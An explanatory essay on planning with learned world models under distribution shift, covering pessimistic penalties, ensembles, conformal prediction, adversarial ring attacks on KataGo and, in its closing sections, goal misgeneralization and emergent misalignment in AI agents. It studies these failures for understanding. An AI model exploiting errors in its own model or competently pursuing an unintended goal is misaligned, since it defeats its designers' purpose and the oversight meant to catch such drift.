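Suppose the policy that collected the data is worth 50 and has a total penalty of 1. A second policy is worth 70 with a penalty of 5, and a third, which strays further from the data, is worth 90 with a penalty of 25. The formula subtracts twice the penalty from each value, giving 48, 60 and 40, so the planner's result is guaranteed to be worth at least 60. The planner can choose a policy that departs from the data when the likely gain is large compared with the possible error.

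In practice neither condition holds. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, λ should be 99 in theory, so an error of about 1% would cancel the largest possible reward. Developers therefore choose λ by trial. For u, Yu and colleagues trained several models that each predict the noise in their own answers, and used the largest of these estimates. They acknowledge that this method has no theoretical guarantee.

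They tested the method on recordings of simulated robots, without letting it collect more data. In two tests, the robot had to do something that the recorded policies had not been trained to do.

| New task | Recorded behaviour | Best run in the data | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumps while running | Running | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant runs at a 30-degree angle | Running straight ahead | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |

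The penalty also raised scores on 11 of 12 standard datasets. The exception was a dataset for a hopping robot, recorded partly from an expert. When the data already contain excellent behaviour, planning with a model can be worse than imitating the recorded actions. On a scale where the expert gets 100, imitation scored 112 on this dataset, while planning scored 56 without the penalty and 24 with it.

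A method called MOReL applies the same idea more strictly. According to *UNIQ* (2026), it marks off the states where its models disagree too much and gives an unlimited penalty for entering them. Kearns and Singh's planner similarly merged all unknown states into a single state with no reward. Yu and colleagues prefer a graded penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

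For design problems, Trabucco and colleagues build the pessimism into the model. During training, they search for inputs that the model rates highly, as an optimiser would, and lower its scores for them. If they lower the scores too little, the model still overrates bad designs, but if they lower them too much, the optimiser never moves beyond the designs in the dataset.

Robots show both kinds of failure. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside a learned model, with different values of λ. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but collided with things or failed to walk when tested outside it. At 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still. A λ of 1 worked. A developer could not have found the right value from rewards in the model alone, because the policies that failed outside the model also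 scored well in it. Choosing λ therefore requires tests outside the model, which is awkward if the method is meant to avoid them.

The researchers also trained a policy with λ set to 1 on about an hour of recordings from the real robot, then ran it on the robot. The recordings contained no falls or collisions, so the model had to be accurate only within a narrow range of normal walking, and the penalty kept the policy within that range.

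### Models that agree and are wrong

Most estimates of u come from an ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the data or from different random starting points. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful and can differ more where data are scarce. Li, Krause and Hutter found that disagreement among five networks rose with the actual error as the model predicted further ahead. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest gap between any two models' predictions to decide when to cut short the simulated runs in which a policy trains. Without this check, the policy did worse than the one it was meant to improve.

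But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the members share. Suppose we fit five straight lines to the five test drives from the first section, leaving out a different drive each time. At 30 m/s the lines predict braking distances between 48.1 and 52.1 metres, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 metres. Adding two standard deviations as a safety margin gives about 53 metres, but the car needs 90 to stop. The predictions are close together because all five lines have distance growing in proportion to speed.

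A member with a different assumption would help. The quadratic model predicts 90 metres, so including it would produce a disagreement of about 40 metres and a clear warning. But developers usually give every ensemble member the same architecture, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The size of the disagreement also varies from task to task, as *UNIQ* points out, so a λ that works for one robot may be wrong for another.

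### Planning for the worst case

A planner can choose the action whose worst result across a set of models is best, instead of penalizing disagreement among them. Suppose again that fog limits the view to 50 metres and the planner wants the highest speed from which the car can stop in time.

| Models in the set | Highest speed at which all of them predict a stop within 50 metres |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 29.9 m/s |
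| Also the quadratic for a dry road | 22.4 m/s |
| Also a wet road, with half the deceleration | 15.8 m/s |
| Also ice, with a tenth of the deceleration | 7.1 m/s |

Adding the quadratic model to the set prevents a crash on a dry road, and adding the wet road prevents one in rain. Adding ice makes the car drive at 25 km/h even in summer. The set has to include a possibility close to the truth, but each further possibility can only make the plan more cautious.

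Planning for the average result across the set is less cautious. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that a policy's average value over the plausible models is never below its worst-case value. Maximising this average also rewards actions that help identify the right model. The car could brake gently at low speed, measure how quickly it slows, and then rule out ice. But an average can hide a small chance of disaster, unless the designer penalises disaster heavily enough in the reward.

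Robot developers often train policies in a simulator whose friction, lighting and other settings change at random. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this tends to produce policies that work better on real robots, but that too much variety can lower performance. A larger network often recovers some of the loss. Developers still need to find out what the simulator gets wrong. In the paper's experiments with legged robots, the main errors came from motor behaviour and from delays that the simulator left out. Once the simulator modelled both accurately, agile gaits learned in it worked on a real robot without any data from that robot.

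### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

A rollout is a run of predicted steps inside a model. Errors can compound from step to step, so a developer can limit the damage by keeping rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested a method that starts each rollout from a real recorded state, predicts a few steps, and trains the policy on the result. The policy also keeps acting in the real environment and adding to the data.

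Their theory gives a lower limit on the policy's real value and shows how it changes with the length of the rollouts. Going from k steps to k + 1 raises the limit if

model error < γᵏ × policy change

where the model error is measured on the new policy, and the policy change is how far its action probabilities have moved from those of the policy that collected the data. With γ at 0.99, a policy change of 0.10 and a model error of 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If nobody has measured the error on the new policy, the theory has to assume that it is at least twice the policy change. The best length is then zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues' measurements were more encouraging, because models with more data also coped better with changes of policy.

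On a simulated hopping robot, gradually lengthening the model's rollouts from 1 step to 15 worked best, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The policy's returns in the model closely matched its real returns, so it was probably not exploiting the model's errors. On other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real returns.

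The new data were probably essential to this success. Yu and colleagues tested the same method when it could not collect any (the column without a penalty). On the ant task it scored 14, while the best recorded run had scored 2,312.

Short plans can also work when the planner starts again after every action, as the feedback controller did on the sloping road. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that looks only three steps ahead. A learned policy proposes five short action sequences, the planner improves each one using the model's gradients, and the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence. Over 24 simulated tasks, its mean score was 20.5% higher than that of BMPC, the system it was built on. The planner it replaced normally looks three steps ahead too, so this gain is not evidence for short horizons. Better evidence is that scores on some tasks fell when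 Spieler and Behnke lengthened the horizon.

Dream-MPC also subtracts a small penalty when several learned estimates of long-term value disagree. Adding this penalty to BMPC's planner helped slightly on two of three groups of tasks. Adding it to TD-MPC2, an older system quite similar to BMPC, lowered scores on all three.

Shortening the horizon also moves some of the risk from the world model to the learned estimate of what happens beyond the horizon. The ring attacks on KataGo exploited this kind of estimate.

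### Collecting data where the model is wrong

When a policy exploits an error in the real world, the result is also a new training example, so Ibarz and colleagues recommend alternating between acting and retraining. A little real data can improve performance a lot if the model already has most of what it needs. They describe a robot that learned to grasp objects in simulation and succeeded in 70% of its real attempts. After 5,000 real grasps, its success rate was 91%, a level that had previously taken more than 500,000.

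Where collecting new data is too dangerous, people can often recognise an impossible prediction without testing it, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to repair models. In their method, RENEW, a judge chooses the more realistic of two imagined transitions. Training then raises the model's probability for the chosen transition relative to the other. Most of the comparisons involve states where an ensemble's predictions differ.

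The researchers began with models that had learned mazes from only 500 recorded moves. On 10-by-10 mazes, answers to 1,600 questions raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, while answers to the same number of questions about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In a box-pushing puzzle, questions about random states made the model worse, apparently because the training overwrote things it had already got right.

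A model trained entirely on such comparisons needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. The judge in these tests was also a program that knew the true rules, so human judges might do worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors, not whether a planner could still exploit the repaired model. That model still got 2.8% of moves wrong, and a planner might find an error that lets it plan a path through a wall.

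### Alarms and fallback controllers

A system can also keep making ambitious plans but switch to a simpler controller when a plan looks dangerous. Li, Krause and Hutter used a basic version of this approach while their robot collected data. The software picked a random speed and direction, predicted where the robot would end up, and picked again if that was outside a safety area. After a set number of failed attempts, it sent the robot back towards the centre.

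This arrangement works because the fallback is simple and the check happens before the robot moves. A car could apply a similar rule by allowing the planner's next action only if the car could still stop afterwards. At 30 m/s with ten decisions a second, the car travels 3 metres between decisions and needs 90 metres to brake, so the fallback has to take over at least 93 metres before a stationary lorry. With the straight-line braking model, it would not take over until about 53 metres. The fallback therefore depends on a model too, but only of braking, which engineers can test at every speed and on wet roads. In Tempe, the software's alarm came too late for its fallback to prevent the crash.

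An alarm for unfamiliar inputs also goes off on some familiar ones. The detector in the earlier example flagged 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the developer raised the threshold until there was only one false alarm an hour, the detector would catch only about 13% of unfamiliar images, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Requiring several alarms in a row would help with brief errors, but it would also delay the handover.

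### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees how often the intervals contain the true value. Suppose engineers fit a braking model and then make 99 more test drives. They measure the size of each prediction error and find that the 90th smallest is 0.3 metres. They then report every later prediction as plus or minus 0.3 metres.

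If the next drive takes place under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true distance. This holds for any model and any number of test drives large enough to rank, though a poor model produces wider intervals.

The argument requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. A shift breaks this assumption. If all 99 test drives were between 8 and 12 m/s, the straight-line model's interval at 30 m/s runs from 49.9 to 50.5 metres, but the true distance is 90 metres. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds on average, not for each case. If 5% of drives are in rain, the intervals could miss the true distance on all of them and still contain it on 90% of drives overall.

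An optimiser breaks exchangeability by itself, because it uses a model fitted to past data to choose the next inputs. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes an extension of conformal prediction that restores the guarantee for designs chosen this way. It weights each past example by the ratio of its input's probability under the search to its probability in the training data. This works if both probabilities are known, as they can be when a laboratory generates its protein variants by a known random process. Otherwise someone has to estimate the ratio, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the search moves away from the data. The prediction intervals also grow wider, which reflects the real uncertainty but may leave them too wide to guide decisions.

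### Caution and discovery

A planner that stays within its data can't find anything new. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe this dilemma in protein design. A protein with a property nobody has measured before must differ from the known ones, and the model is least trustworthy on proteins that differ in this way.

Search methods in this field therefore often add uncertainty to the score where a pessimistic planner subtracts it. With λ at 2 in the earlier example, adding the penalty gives the familiar option a score of 1.52 and the unfamiliar one 4.5. The laboratory makes the unfamiliar design, finds that it is worthless, and adds the result to the data. This is sensible if the test costs little and the next round can use the result. The project could succeed even if 99 of 100 unfamiliar proteins failed, whereas a car that favored unfamiliar roads in this way could crash before it learned from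 them.

How much caution is worthwhile also depends on the problem. Fannjiang and Listgarten report two searches, one for proteins that glow brighter in red and one for proteins that glow brighter in blue. In both, searching more aggressively raised the predicted brightness but also widened the conformal intervals. For blue, the predictions could rise much further before the intervals became as wide as those for red, so an engineer could reasonably search more aggressively for blue proteins.

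Knowledge from outside the training data, such as the physics built into the quadratic braking model, can ease the trade-off. Fannjiang and Listgarten expect physical models of proteins to be about equally accurate everywhere, though learned models are more accurate close to the training data. They describe a method that uses the learned model's uncertainty to combine the two. Adding physical knowledge helps only as far as people understand the relevant physics, and for many protein properties they understand little of it.

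Training a model cautiously does not always make it safer later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data could exploit errors in a learned reward more once they continued training on their own new answers. Developers had assumed that staying close to the original model would make this later stage safer.

### When an opponent adapts to the remedy

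None of these tests included an opponent who searched for weaknesses in the remedy. The effect of such an opponent would depend on how each remedy works, and the Go attacks give some indication of what to expect.

Penalties and ensembles probably help least against an opponent. An opponent with a copy of the system can look for situations where all the models agree and are wrong, like the five straight lines at 30 m/s. Yu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the environment responds to actions in a fixed way, which is false if an opponent changes tactics after studying the policy. Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee, since inputs an opponent chooses are not exchangeable with past ones.

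Replanning lets a system respond to an opponent's latest move, but KataGo replanned before every move and still lost. New data help if developers can find and fix weaknesses faster than opponents can find new ones. KataGo's developers had not managed this by May 2024.

Worst-case planning is more robust in principle because its guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each possibility is. If an opponent can wet the road but can't freeze it, 15.8 m/s is safe in the fog whatever the opponent does. But the designer has to list everything the opponent could do, which is feasible for road surfaces and much harder for the behaviour of other drivers. A fallback controller is similarly robust if it relies only on physics the opponent can't change and sensors the opponent can't fool.

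With both remedies, an opponent can still win by triggering the caution on purpose. For example, a person can stop a careful car by stepping in front of it. A power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo's cars by triggering their caution.

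## Is novelty a general weakness of systems that plan with a learned model?

Repaired Go programs kept losing to new attackers, and planners picked out the errors in their own models. One might conclude that an opponent can beat any system that plans with a learned model by creating conditions it has never met. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Every learned model is wrong somewhere.
2. An opponent can find where.
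3. The system will not notice in time.
4. The opponent can act effectively there.
5. The weakness survives its first use.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

### Who has argued for and against it

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff worked on the KataGo attacks, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that learned systems in general are "exploitable by default". It knew of none doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Years of work on image classifiers had brought only partial protection. A leading 2022 defence could guarantee a correct answer on 77.8% of ImageNet photographs if an attacker altered them very slightly, but on only 54.6% if the alterations were three times as large, which people still could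 not see.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone solves this problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever does. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI also granted that much of the problem may come from the systems' incompetence, and that greater capability often helps. For example, image classifiers that first train on broad data are harder to fool.

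Commenters on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, a forum post about the Go attacks, disagreed about how general the problem is. One called the ring attack "a curiosity at best" and expected more training to remove it. Another set out the opposing view, that such failures are inherent in deep learning, and asked sceptics to predict which systems would not have them. By May 2024 the first commenter's prediction looked wrong, because the weakness had remained after every attempted repair and a change of architecture.

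The concern extends beyond games. ekr (2026), in *AI security policy*, writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, and that an agent's behaviour can't be trusted once the agent has read anything from a third party. The current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

All this is good evidence that complicated learned systems have errors and that a determined attacker can find some of them. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because many of the systems could not learn during the attack and the attackers could practise as much as their resources allowed.

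### What novelty costs the opponent

An opponent who leads a system into unfamiliar conditions has to act in them too, so novelty helps the weaker side only if it harms the stronger side more. Suppose that over 50 moves in familiar positions, a strong player makes one serious error and a weak player makes five. If unfamiliar positions raise both totals to ten, the game becomes even. But if they raise the strong player's total to three and the weak player's to twenty, the weak player is worse off than before.

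Whether novelty is a weakness depends on who learns the new conditions faster, and that may not be the human. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did in the ARC games, which were new to both. This result may not carry over to a street or a market, but it shows that changing the rules doesn't always favour people.

The successful Go attackers avoided most of this disadvantage by practising until the strange positions were unfamiliar only to the victim. Even then, they learned little beyond that victim's habits. An experienced player commenting on the forum post noticed that the trained attacker often reaches a winning position, blunders it away several times, and wins only because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. Another program might punish the blunders by accident, which helps explain why the attacker won so few games against other programs.

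People who have learned the trick play differently. The same commenter says that once they are winning, they leave the program almost no way to recover, and that their version of the trick seems to transfer better between programs.

Go also makes preparation unusually easy, because an attacker can rehearse against an exact copy of the target system under the exact rules. Someone planning to confuse a company's trading system would have no copy of the other traders, and each real test would cost money and might reveal the plan. The attacker's predictions would therefore be as untested as the trading system's.

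### Planners, policies and people

Evidence from games suggests that planning itself does not cause the weakness. The simulated robots that lost to a collapsing blocker were model-free, meaning they learned a policy from rewards without training a separate world model, and they did not plan ahead. KataGo resisted the ring attacker better when it searched more. But KataGo plans with the exact rules of Go, so this result only shows that planning helps when the model of the next step is right.

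Planning with a learned world model adds a risk because the search favours actions whose value the model overestimates. A fixed policy doesn't run this search when it is used, although its training may have exploited errors in a learned reward.

A capable agent may need a world model, even if nobody builds one into it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. Their proof extracts this knowledge from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot will try a sticky door 50 times and must first choose whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. If the door opens on 70% of attempts, a competent robot changes its choice when k is around 35, so an observer can work out the 70% by varying k and finding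 where the choice changes.

Let P be the true probability of some result, n the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for the door is at most about 0.10. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error is at most 0.021, about twice the probability. A competent agent may therefore act as if such an event never happens, and an opponent could look for weaknesses in how the agent handles such events.

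The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the rules never change. It does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, whose choices need not contain any world model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average, and proves related results for agents that see only part of the state. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Both planners and model-free agents may therefore lack those distinctions.

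FAR.AI suggests that humans may also have adversarial examples, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can inspect a brain the way they can inspect a network. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagines someone querying a simulator of the chess player Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line. Nobody has run such an attack on a person, so comparing KataGo's record with a human champion's is not quite fair.

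The ring attack does suggest one real difference, since human novices can learn the general defence that KataGo's networks missed. Greater experience of rings doesn't explain this, because human players seldom meet large, dangerous ones either. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimates in the same discussion that such rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

### Noticing and learning during use

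A system is easiest to beat when it never changes. Wu reported that training on ring positions changed many of KataGo's evaluations within two months, but this learning took place between versions, so it could not help a program already losing a match. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that repairs to machine-learning systems often close a security hole only partly, and can be expensive or reduce performance.

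Some current systems learn much faster than this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned the rules of each ARC game while playing it, so an attack that relied on one fixed misunderstanding would have had little time to work. The games did not adapt to the player, so it is unknown how well fast learning protects a system against an opponent who keeps changing the rules.

A planner can also track which shift may have happened. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that holds probabilities for both the current state and the kind of environment it is in. Suppose a car starts with a 5% probability that the road is wet and a 95% probability that it is dry, and each reading from gentle braking is ten times as likely on a wet road as on a dry one. The probability of a wet road rises to 34% after one reading, 84% after two and 98% after three. But if the road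 is icy and the planner considers only wet and dry roads, it can't identify the ice however many readings it takes.

How a model divides up what it has learned affects how quickly it can adapt. One model might store how often it rains separately from how rain affects braking. When the weather changes, it has to relearn only how often it rains. A model that instead stores how often the car brakes badly, and how likely it is to be raining when that happens, has to relearn both. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that when the cause changes, a model that stores the cause separately from its effect on other things adapts faster by a large factor.

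A system that can't adapt to new inputs might still be able to stop. In a forum discussion titled *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one commenter proposes that a robot should keep predicting what its sensors will show, add up its errors, and shut down when the total is unusually high. This directly tests whether the world model still works, which detectors of unfamiliar inputs often fail to do. However, the robot would shut down only after the errors had occurred, which would often have been too late for KataGo in the ring attack.

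How much a weakness is worth to an opponent depends on how many times it works. If an attack costs $100 to find and earns $5 per use, it has to work more than 20 times to make a profit. It may work thousands of times against a program that doesn't learn. But if the program learns to counter it after two or three losses, the attack isn't worth finding unless a single success would cover the cost.

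### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent that performs well across a wide enough range of new conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of what affects its results. Performing well here means having low regret, a small gap between the agent's expected result and that of the best possible policy. A causal model records which variables influence which others, so it can be used to predict what will happen when something changes one of them.

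Suppose an agent can drive a car slowly, which is worth 0, or fast, which is worth 10 without ice and −90 with it. Driving fast is better if the chance of ice is below 10%. Ice forms on 40% of cold nights and never on warm ones. If the night will be cold with probability q, the chance of ice is 0.4q, so the best choice changes from fast to slow when q passes 25%. An observer who sees the agent switch at 25% can deduce that ice forms on 40% of cold nights. An agent that switched at 50% would be acting as if ice formed on only 20% of cold nights, and it would do worse than the best policy whenever q was between 25% and 50%. The proof uses many such mixtures of conditions to recover the whole causal model.

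The direction of cause also matters. Suppose ice switches on a warning light. If the light comes on because of a known fault instead, the best speed does not change, but an agent that had learned only that the light and ice occur together would slow down. Records of how often two things occur together generally cannot settle which causes which, so the agent needs further assumptions or data from cases where something changed one of them.

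The theorem covers shifts that act on variables already in the environment:

- setting a variable to a fixed value or moving it by a fixed amount
- adding noise to it
- hiding one of the agent's inputs
- random mixtures of such changes.

It leaves out new variables, biased selection of cases and changes to the agent's goal. It also excludes tasks such as driving, in which the agent's actions alter the parts of the world that determine its results. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this last restriction.

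Another limit is that the agent in the theorem receives a description of the shift. Richens and Everitt point out that unknown shifts are harder, so an agent that copes with them needs at least the same knowledge. But a causal model alone does not tell a car whether the warning light is faulty. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that real agents have to use their sensors to find out what has shifted. It adds that, because the theorem is about behaviour, the agent may not contain a separate part that works as a causal model, even though an observer can reconstruct one from the agent's choices.

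Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret under known shifts of this kind. Novelty is therefore not a weakness in principle for an agent that has such a model and can tell what has changed. The theorem doesn't show that any existing system meets these conditions, and it doesn't cover an opponent who can introduce something truly new.

### Competently pursuing the wrong goal

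The failures described so far have mostly been losses of competence, but a system in new conditions can also stay competent and pursue something its designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

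The reward was correct throughout. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, so the rewards didn't distinguish between them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward.

Later work showed that more varied training can fix these simple cases. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the training coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without rewards, and went back for a coin where the standard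 agent got stuck.

Developers do not always know which variation is missing from training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method that selects training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly in levels where that goal and the intended one require different behavior, so the method selects those levels more often. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, this worked when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the goals, too few for random selection to succeed. The method still requires that some such levels exist and that their rewards are correct.

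The problem is harder to study in language models, because nobody can list their goals as simply as "coin" and "right". *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates the problem to the more recent finding that further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a model behave badly on many others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that over a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone detects it.

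### Would unfamiliar conditions make a capable system harmless?

Some people hope that an AI system with bad aims would become incompetent far from its training data. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a model can behave intelligently only by using parts that were active during training, since training could not have shaped the others. The forum discussion mentioned above turns this into the conjecture that a system will not act intelligently in conditions too unfamiliar for its aims to be right.

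CoinRun is a small counterexample. The agent used its jumping and dodging skills throughout training, and they still worked when the coin moved. Commenters in the discussion make the same point, that a system's skills can keep working while it pursues something else. This is consistent with Christiano's premise, because the agent needs no new skills to do it.

Whether skills or aims fail first probably depends on what has changed. Moving a coin doesn't change the laws of motion, so the agent can still jump, whereas changing gravity might make it fall into every pit. The post *Alignment as an evaluation problem* predicts that powerful systems will keep their competence but lose their values, because the most useful tasks are very different from the original training and developers never tested the systems' values on them. This is plausible where tasks reward competence directly, but the coin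 experiments are weak evidence for such a broad prediction.

Others expect competence to fail as well. In the discussion of *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, one participant argues that developers debug a system only for its intended work, so nobody would have debugged the geopolitical skills of an AI designed to make paperclips. This is some reason to expect early systems to make serious mistakes outside their field, but it doesn't show which mistakes they would make or whether they would recover from them.

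Langosco and colleagues consider a competent system with the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results. Moving the coin defeated the designers' purpose but left the agent just as good at getting past enemies. A good causal model would not correct the wrong goal, since it is equally useful for any goal.

Novel inputs are therefore an unreliable safeguard. They might disable a system's skills, but they might equally leave those skills intact and change what the system uses them for. Even if the system did become less competent, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues that this would reduce the risk of deliberate harm only slightly and for a short time, and warns that such a system could cause a catastrophe by accident.
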